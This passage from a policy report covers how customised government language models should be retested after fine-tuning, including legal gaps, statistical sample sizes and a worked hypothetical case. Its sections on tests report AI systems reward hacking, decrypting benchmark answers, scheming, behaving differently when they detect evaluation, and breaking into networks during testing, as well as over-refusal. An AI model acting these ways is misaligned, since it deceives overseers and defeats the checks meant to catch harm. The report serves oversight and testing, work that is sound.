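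Another section of the Senate committee's bill would make the Department plan for flaws that AI discovers in software and update its definition of a vulnerability to include "artificial intelligence-specific behavioral flaws", such as prompt injection, in which hidden text gives a model new instructions, and data poisoning. The plan would also have to consider what retraining is needed to fix them. If officials read "behavioral flaws" broadly, they could treat a loss of refusals as a security matter, which the existing accreditation process would then have to address. This is only a possibility, since neither example is ordinary fine-tuning that went wrong.

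Some drafters treat fine-tuning as a separate activity. A Senate bill published on the federal site govinfo defines a covered contract to include "fine-tuning" an AI model for the Department, alongside training, evaluation and hosting. Such a definition would make it much harder for a contractor to argue that it had only configured the model.

Meanwhile, the number of models that need checking is growing. Vincent notes that in May 2026 the Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy AI on its classified networks. Even if each company supplied only one model and replaced it twice a year, the Department would have to test 16 new models a year, plus any customised versions.

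### Voluntary federal testing

The federal government also started a voluntary model-testing programme, in which the National Security Agency has a key role. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The agency could plausibly test government versions, because it has cleared staff and can handle secret questions. But a voluntary programme can't fill the gap in the rules, because a developer can decline to submit a model, or submit the commercial version instead of the customised one. If an agency or its contractor did the fine-tuning, the developer may not have the finished model to submit.

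### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines changes to a model in much more detail, but it doesn't apply to most of the models in question. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". A European defence ministry could therefore fine-tune a commercial model for intelligence work without any duty under the Act to retest it. If the ministry later lent that model to the police or a disaster relief agency, the exclusion would no longer cover that use.

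Under the Act, a civilian system classed as high-risk needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", and whoever made the change takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Fine-tuning could count as a substantial change. The assessment covers accuracy, robustness and human oversight as well as cybersecurity, so it concerns behaviour too, but it doesn't specifically measure refusals or whether a model flatters its users. The provider also keeps a good deal of control, because it carries out many of these assessments itself and a change it described in advance doesn't count as substantial. A developer who expected to fine-tune a model every month could write that into the first assessment.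 In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules beyond their original start date of August 2026.

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately. According to guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold instead. For the most powerful models, that threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

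This is a clear test and a cheap one to apply, but it has almost nothing to do with how far the model's behaviour has changed. A common estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute depends on the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens it trains on. Full fine-tuning leaves the number of weights unchanged, so a client reaches a third of the original compute only by training on a third as many tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts the limit at about 5 trillion. Guo and colleagues removed most of that model's refusals with only 100 everyday examples. If each example had 200 tokens and the model saw it five times, the run used 100,000 tokens, or about one fifty-millionth of the limit.

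The guideline is meant to decide who must do all of a provider's paperwork, and it would be absurd to require that of every small firm that adapts a chatbot. When the original developer does the fine-tuning, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's duties still apply. For the most powerful models, those duties include adversarial testing. The rule is weakest when a client or contractor does the fine-tuning, because they stay under the limit and the developer may never see the result.

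### The United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence has rules for the systems that the EU's rules leave out. Its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, was published in November 2024 and applies to AI across the ministry. It treats safety, legal and ethical assurance as continuing throughout a system's life, so a team that retrains a model should check it again. In each part of the ministry, senior officers with named responsibility for AI are accountable for this assurance.

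The checks in JSP 936 cover much more than security. They follow the ministry's principles for AI, which include reliability, human understanding of the system, and the reduction of bias and harm. In this respect, JSP 936 suits a customised language model better than FedRAMP does.

The ministry applies this policy to itself. The policy sets no fixed threshold for when a change requires a complete new assessment, so those responsible for a project have to judge what is proportionate. That flexibility makes sense for a document that covers everything from logistics software to weapons, but it also means that two teams could fine-tune the same model in the same way and test it very differently.

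### Where the gaps are

The table compares the main rules and proposals, along with the Department's own practice.

| Rule or practice | Does fine-tuning count? | Who decides? | What do testers check? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Depends largely on where data go | Cloud provider | Security | Lost refusals may not count |
| US authorization to operate | If it may affect security or privacy | Authorising official | Security | Behaviour tests are optional |
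| Tests of new Claude models | Yes, if it produces a new model | Department and cloud providers | Both | Baselines and pass marks are not public |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Department | Both | Weapons only |
| M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | Agency | Both | Excludes national security systems |
| M-26-04 | Principles still apply afterwards | Agency | No test required | Excludes national security systems |
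| 2026 act, section 1533 | Not mentioned | Department | Both | No retest after a change |
| 2026 act, section 6603 | Not mentioned | Intelligence agencies | Both | Focuses on testing before purchase |
| House proposal on Directive 3000.09 | If "material" | Department | Both | "Material" has no definition |
| October 2026 Senate bill | If it leads to "concerning" behaviour | Contractor, under Department rules | No test required | Contractor may not see the behaviour |
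| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | If "substantial" | Mostly the provider | Both | Excludes military use |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above a third of original compute, for outside modifiers | Modifier | Both, for the most powerful models | Small runs can do great damage |
| JSP 936 | Yes, by implication | Ministry of Defence | Both | No fixed trigger for a full reassessment |

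## What should re-evaluation after customisation test, and who should run it?

Anyone who changes a government model should run the same tests on the changed version and its base version, then explain every difference in behaviour that nobody asked for. Existing rules mostly let the people who made the change decide whether to do this. Most of the necessary tests already exist. Collecting enough answers to detect rare failures is harder, as is finding a tester who has access to the model and no stake in the result.

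### Which changes should trigger a test?

Regulators like computing power as a trigger because it is easy to count, but the fine-tuning runs that removed models' refusals in experiments used a tiny fraction of the European Commission's threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer can also train a model to just below a threshold and do the rest of the work as fine-tuning, so that neither stage exceeds it alone.

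The number of training examples is no better a guide to which models need re-evaluation. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 100 everyday examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent after training on 5,000. A rule that exempted models trained on small datasets would have missed the worse of these two.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out other possible triggers. One is the type of data, such as material on chemical or biological weapons. This would catch some dangerous archives, but would miss the harmless examples that damaged Qwen. Weapons data is also hard to separate from ordinary biology. Another trigger is whether the conditions behind the model's original safety case (the argument that it is safe enough to use) still hold. That is close to the right question, but nobody can answer it without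 testing the modified model.

It seems better to re-evaluate after any change to the weights, however small, and to vary the size of the test with the kind of change. The table lists suggested minimums for each kind.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Any change to the weights, including a small adapter | All tests, on both versions |
| New instructions or a new written policy | Refusal, over-refusal and honesty, with the new text in place |
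| A filter or monitor relaxed or switched off | Known harmful and harmless requests, through the whole system |
| Reasoning shortened or switched off | All tests, at the new setting |
| A new base version | All tests, after a review of which changes the client still wants |
| A looser usage policy alone | None, but the client should check whether the model refuses what the contract now allows |

For a minor adapter, 300 harmful requests per version would be enough for a first screen. A sample of that size can detect a rise in the attack success rate from 2 to 7 per cent, and many of the losses in the fine-tuning experiments were far larger. A model intended for thousands of analysts, or one trained on weapons reports, needs the full test regardless of the screening result.

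### A list of intended changes

The tester can also use the list of requests that the client draws up for training as a reference. The client has to finish the list before training starts, because afterwards the client will be tempted to say that whatever happened was what it had planned.

Each entry should also list which users may ask. One might read: "Cleared analysts may ask how a named group builds roadside bombs. The model should explain this at the level of detail in the source reports, but refuse to improve the design." An entry such as "fewer refusals on military subjects" would be useless, because almost any result would satisfy it.

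Every other measured difference from the base version then counts as a defect until someone with authority accepts it. This is strict, since some accidental changes will be improvements, such as a fine-tuned model that flatters its users less. But accepting an improvement takes only one signature, and an unexplained improvement is still a sign that the training did something nobody understood.

Re-evaluation for accreditation should also compare the customised model with the original model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) mostly compares a model trained on harmful advice with a copy trained on correct advice to the same questions. This helps find a cause because it separates the effect of the bad content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. But the copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on correct medical advice refused 19 percentage points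 fewer harmful requests than the original, and comparing the two fine-tuned copies would not reveal that loss.

When the developer replaces the base version, the tester should also compare the new customised model with the last approved one. Neither comparison is enough alone, because users notice changes from the previous model and small losses can add up over several versions.

### Running both versions through the same tests

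| Test | What both versions receive | What counts as a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests from every category, some plain and some disguised | A higher ASR on anything outside the list |
| Over-refusal | Legitimate requests from real work | Refusals that the list was meant to remove, or new ones |
| Honesty | Questions with known answers, unanswerable questions, and questions with a wrong guess attached | More errors, fewer admissions of ignorance, or more agreement with wrong guesses |
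| Agent behaviour | Tasks with software tools, where the model could cheat or exceed its orders | More cheating or unauthorised actions |
| Monitors | Known harmful and harmless requests | Missed alarms or more false ones |

Re-evaluation should report a separate score for each trait, because an overall score can hide a drop in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and tested it on seven traits. The combined score changed by no more than the noise, but the score for turning down extra power or resources fell by about 18 points.

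Chat questions are also a poor guide to how a model behaves as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and others in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training with chat-style prompts then made it look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

The tester should run every test with reasoning on and again with it off, because reasoning can hide the damage customisation does. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest looked the same as those of a copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the copy did. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Operators often shorten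 reasoning to save time and money, so an agency could accredit a model that behaves well and then expose the damage by changing the reasoning setting. This result comes from one small model, and nobody knows whether reasoning hides as much in larger ones.

Software will have to grade most of the answers. Its mistakes matter less here than in other kinds of testing, because they largely cancel in the comparison if it makes the same ones on the original and customised models. But a person should read anything serious that it flags. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested four models for sabotage of safety research, its automatic grader flagged some transcripts, and every one that staff reviewed was a false alarm (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

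### How many answers are enough?

A customised model that refuses all of 300 test requests for help with nerve agents could still comply about 1 per cent of the time. If p is the true chance of compliance, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.0099. A tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below roughly 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, a hostile insider who asked a thousand times could expect about ten compliant answers.

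Comparing two versions takes more. To detect a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, each version needs about this many prompts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, the formula gives about 1,550 prompts per version. Kaplan gives a figure of about 4,000 for a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. Many published tests are much smaller. With his own set of 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

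Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If every request that got past the base version's safeguards also got past the new version's, about 780 prompts would be enough to detect the rise from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. This reduction is unreliable, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time. That randomness accounted for between 73 and 96 per cent of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons.

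Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one. Answers to six versions of one question tend to be wrong together, which in Kaplan's data increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. In the worst case, 1,550 reworded prompts would be as informative as about 500 separate ones. He also recommends running each model twice and comparing it with itself, to see how large a difference chance alone produces. Both versions of the model should run on the same server, he advises, because moving to another server shifted some of his results by up to three points.

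Testing many categories raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent categories and a 5 per cent significance level, an unchanged model would fail at least one 64 per cent of the time. Evaluators should use fresh prompts to retest any category that fails before anyone orders the contractor to start again.

Whoever changed the model should have to prove that it still meets the standard. If a model passes whenever a test shows "no significant difference", a contractor benefits from testing less, because small tests usually produce that result. The evaluator should instead set the largest acceptable rise in the failure rate in advance, perhaps one percentage point, and approve the model only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise is below that limit.

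### Models that recognise a test

More prompts won't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Frontier models have become fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of safety tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

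Models vary in what they do when they know they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a blatant example. While Anthropic was testing how well Claude Opus 4.6 could find obscure facts on the web, the model worked out which benchmark the questions came from and decrypted the answers.

Anthropic's newer models may change their behaviour more quietly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

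In other cases models behave worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. Testers therefore can't correct for a model recognising a test by subtracting a standard amount, because even the direction of the error depends on the model and the test.

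A model that behaves better under test than in use can pass when it should fail. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give the example of a model that schemes in 5 per cent of tests when the limit is 10 per cent. If it behaves 20 percentage points better under test than in use, its real rate is 25 per cent. They also prove that an average score cannot reveal such a gap, however many trials go into it. Over an equal mix of tests and real use, a model that behaves well in every test and badly in all real use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

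Developers don't yet report enough to settle how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that, according to readings of the model's internal state, this awareness shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card hardly estimates whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

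Paired testing gives some protection, because the effect of recognising a test cancels out if both versions recognise it equally often and react in the same way. But fine-tuning can also change how often a model recognises tests. Kaplan's Qwen model mentioned being tested on 11 to 15 per cent of questions before fine-tuning and after the medical training runs, but on 34 per cent after training on risky financial advice. A model trained on an agency's files would also learn what that agency's work looks like, which could make it more likely to recognise an ordinary public benchmark as a test. The tester should measure recognition in both versions and report it alongside the safety results, as Li and colleagues recommend for safety testing in general.

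An agency's big advantage here is its supply of real requests. Souly and colleagues built a simulated setting to match their own staff's coding sessions with Claude. On ordinary tasks, the best model could distinguish the simulation from real use only 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models still picked out the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research, presumably because people seldom ask for such things. An intelligence agency may have less trouble with this, since its analysts ask alarming questions every day. It could replay logged requests through both the original and customised models, mixed with invented test requests in the same format.

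### Approving a change before it happens

Retesting would be quicker if the official who accredits a model could approve its next few changes at the same time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already do this for medical devices by authorising a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Choi, Kang and Ahn explain in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) that later changes that follow the plan, including retraining, need no new application. If a retrained version fails to meet the criteria set in advance, the FDA's guidance recommends that the manufacturer record the failure and leave the new version out of the device.

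An agency that wants to retrain its model every month could get a similar plan approved. The plan would fix the base version, the source of the data, the training settings, the tests and the limits. A version that passed could go into service without another decision from the accrediting official.

But approving the customisation procedure doesn't make every model it produces safe. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned small models to detect false answers, repeating each training recipe 59 times. One recipe averaged 88 per cent accuracy, above the 70 per cent they required, yet 12 of its 59 runs scored below that. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 nerve agent requests, a developer needs 22 runs without a failure to establish with 90 per cent confidence that a recipe fails no more than one time in ten. It needs 59 for one in twenty at 95 per cent confidence, and 459 for one in a hundred at 99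 per cent.

That many runs is practical for a small model but probably not for a frontier one, though retraining a small adapter takes less compute than repeating full fine-tuning. The guarantee also doesn't extend to new data. A recipe that never failed in 59 runs on one kind of question failed in 20 of 29 on another. Since each monthly fine-tune uses new data, the agency should still test every version it intends to use, and treat the approved plan as a way to reduce paperwork and argument.

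Aviation offers a model for changes made by outsiders. A company that wants to make a major alteration to someone else's aircraft design, such as fitting a different engine, can apply to the US Federal Aviation Administration for a supplemental type certificate. It has to show that the altered aircraft still meets the safety requirements. The certificate covers the alteration and its effects on the original design. A contractor who fine-tunes a commercial model could likewise have to show that the altered model still meets the requirements, even if the base version had already passed.

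Aviation rules also classify a change by its effect on things like weight, balance and strength, not by how much work it took. Changes to models should be classified the same way. But while an engineer can calculate how a heavier engine will affect an aircraft's balance, nobody can yet calculate how 4,000 training examples will affect a model's honesty, so a model has to be tested before anyone decides whether a change is major. Whoever installs an aircraft modification must also check that it is compatible with earlier ones. Similarly, two adapters that passed separately need to be tested in combination before anyone uses them together.

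### One fine-tune from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency's analysts study foreign missile programmes. The commercial model refuses 70 per cent of their questions, and a contractor plans to train an adapter on 4,000 past questions and answers.

The agency first lists what the model should do: answer cleared analysts' questions about missile design at the level of detail in the reports, and summarise extremist propaganda without a lecture. An outside tester with clearance then takes questions from the agency's logs and adds harmful ones in the same style. Everyone agrees that the attack success rate on requests outside the list may rise by no more than one percentage point.

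The contractor trains the adapter, and the tester runs the base and new versions on the agency's server. The new version refuses only 12 per cent of the analysts' legitimate questions, which is what the agency paid for. But on 1,550 harmful requests outside the list, the base version complies with 8 and the new one with 31. Most of the extra answers are phishing emails. The new version also accepts 84 of 400 wrong guesses, compared with 48 for the base version. The contractor rereads the training data and finds that nearly every answer endorsed the analyst's view.

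The alarm that reads the model's internal state catches only 61 of 100 known harmful requests, down from 92, so the tester lowers the alarm's threshold, after which it catches 90.

The agency decides that its analysts don't need phishing emails, though it could have added them to the list with a reason and a signature. The contractor adds some refusals and some answers that correct the analyst to the training data, then trains again. The tester uses fresh questions because the contractor has now seen the old ones. This time the base version complies with 9 requests and the new one with 11. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.4 to +0.7 points, which is inside the limit, and agreement with wrong guesses is back near its old level. After the remaining tests, with reasoning on and off, the official approves that exact adapter together with its instructions, filters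 and reasoning settings.

A contractor who kept retraining until a version passed would eventually succeed by luck. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the standard stricter with each one, and the official should see the results of the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

### Who should run the tests?

| Tester | Access | Independence | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
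| Developer | Knows the base version best, but may never see a client's fine-tune | Low, because it sells the model | Some staff |
| Agency | Good if it hosts the model, though it may lack the developer's tools | Low, because it wants to use the model | Yes |
| Cleared third party | Whatever its contract allows | Depends on who hires it | Yes, but few firms qualify |
| Government institute | Depends on the developer and the agency | Fairly high, though it serves the same government | Some staff, probably too few |

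Heidy Khlaaf objects to AI companies judging their own risks. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far have little evidence behind them and tend to focus on speculative dangers that suit the companies. She also pointed to recent cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such firms are fit to help build guardrails at all.

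The developer should take part in re-evaluation because it knows best how its model fails. It should run its own tests first and hand over the results, prompts and tools. Someone else should then repeat a sample of those tests and choose further questions that the developer hasn't seen.

A government institute is probably the best candidate to run the re-evaluation. The UK institute has already tested an unreleased Claude model, so developers will sometimes cooperate. But its access depends heavily on their goodwill: it received the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. For government versions, the purchase contract should guarantee the institute access to the weights or a private copy, the full reasoning, and the base version. Choi and colleagues suggest that an auditor can go to the training data when it can't leave an organisation. Security-cleared institute staff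 could likewise work inside the agency.

The United States has the beginnings of this. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) reports that the government's AI Action Plan asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with the defence department and other bodies, to help produce a standard on AI assurance for intelligence agencies. The Biden administration's 2024 guidance was more explicit about independence, calling for evaluations by an "independent reviewing authority", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, which finds the newer legislation thin by comparison.

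No institute could test every adapter in government, but one could test the first version of each model and the most sensitive changes, and leave routine changes to the agency's own test office, with spot checks. That only works if the offices use the same tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says that the Department of Defense has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, so two offices could easily approve the same model for different reasons.

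### Delay, secrecy and vetoes

Running a few thousand prompts should take hours rather than months. Most of the delay comes from writing questions, arranging access and deciding what counts as a pass, and the agency can do all of that before a crisis. That preparation matters because commanders will object to waiting for a 1,550-prompt test when they face an enemy, and there is already pressure to test less. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* describes a defence bill, broadly supported by industry, that would have rolled back testing requirements. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues for agile, repeated testing so that evaluation keeps pace with the technology.

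An emergency may still leave no time for the full tests. The accrediting official could then approve a model for 30 days after the short screen, while the full tests continue. If the adapter is separate from the base model, the operator can remove it within minutes. This is a compromise, because the military would be using the least tested model when mistakes kill the most people. It is still better than a permanent exemption, and exemptions granted as urgent tend to become permanent.

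An agency could keep the test prompts and the list of intended changes classified and still publish the number of harmful requests in each broad category and the change in the attack success rate (ASR). If even the categories would reveal a mission, the agency could give the figures to an inspector general or a congressional committee instead.

Fear of a vendor's veto is reasonable after the dispute over Claude. Under this design, neither the developer nor the tester can stop a deployment. They report what changed, and a named official decides whether to accept it, as officials already do with security risks. An agency can have a model that writes phishing emails if the official signs for it. The developer keeps whatever rights its contract gives it. An official under pressure may sign anything, but a signed record at least gives an inspector something to investigate.

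Contractors will also learn to pass the tests. Anthropic found that training on dilemmas like those in a test improved the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. It helps to use new questions and to keep the tester's set from whoever trains the model. After deployment, the agency should also compare a random sample of real answers with what the tests predicted. If the model accepts analysts' wrong guesses 13 per cent of the time in testing but 30 per cent of the time at work, the tests were wrong, and the approval based on them should lapse.
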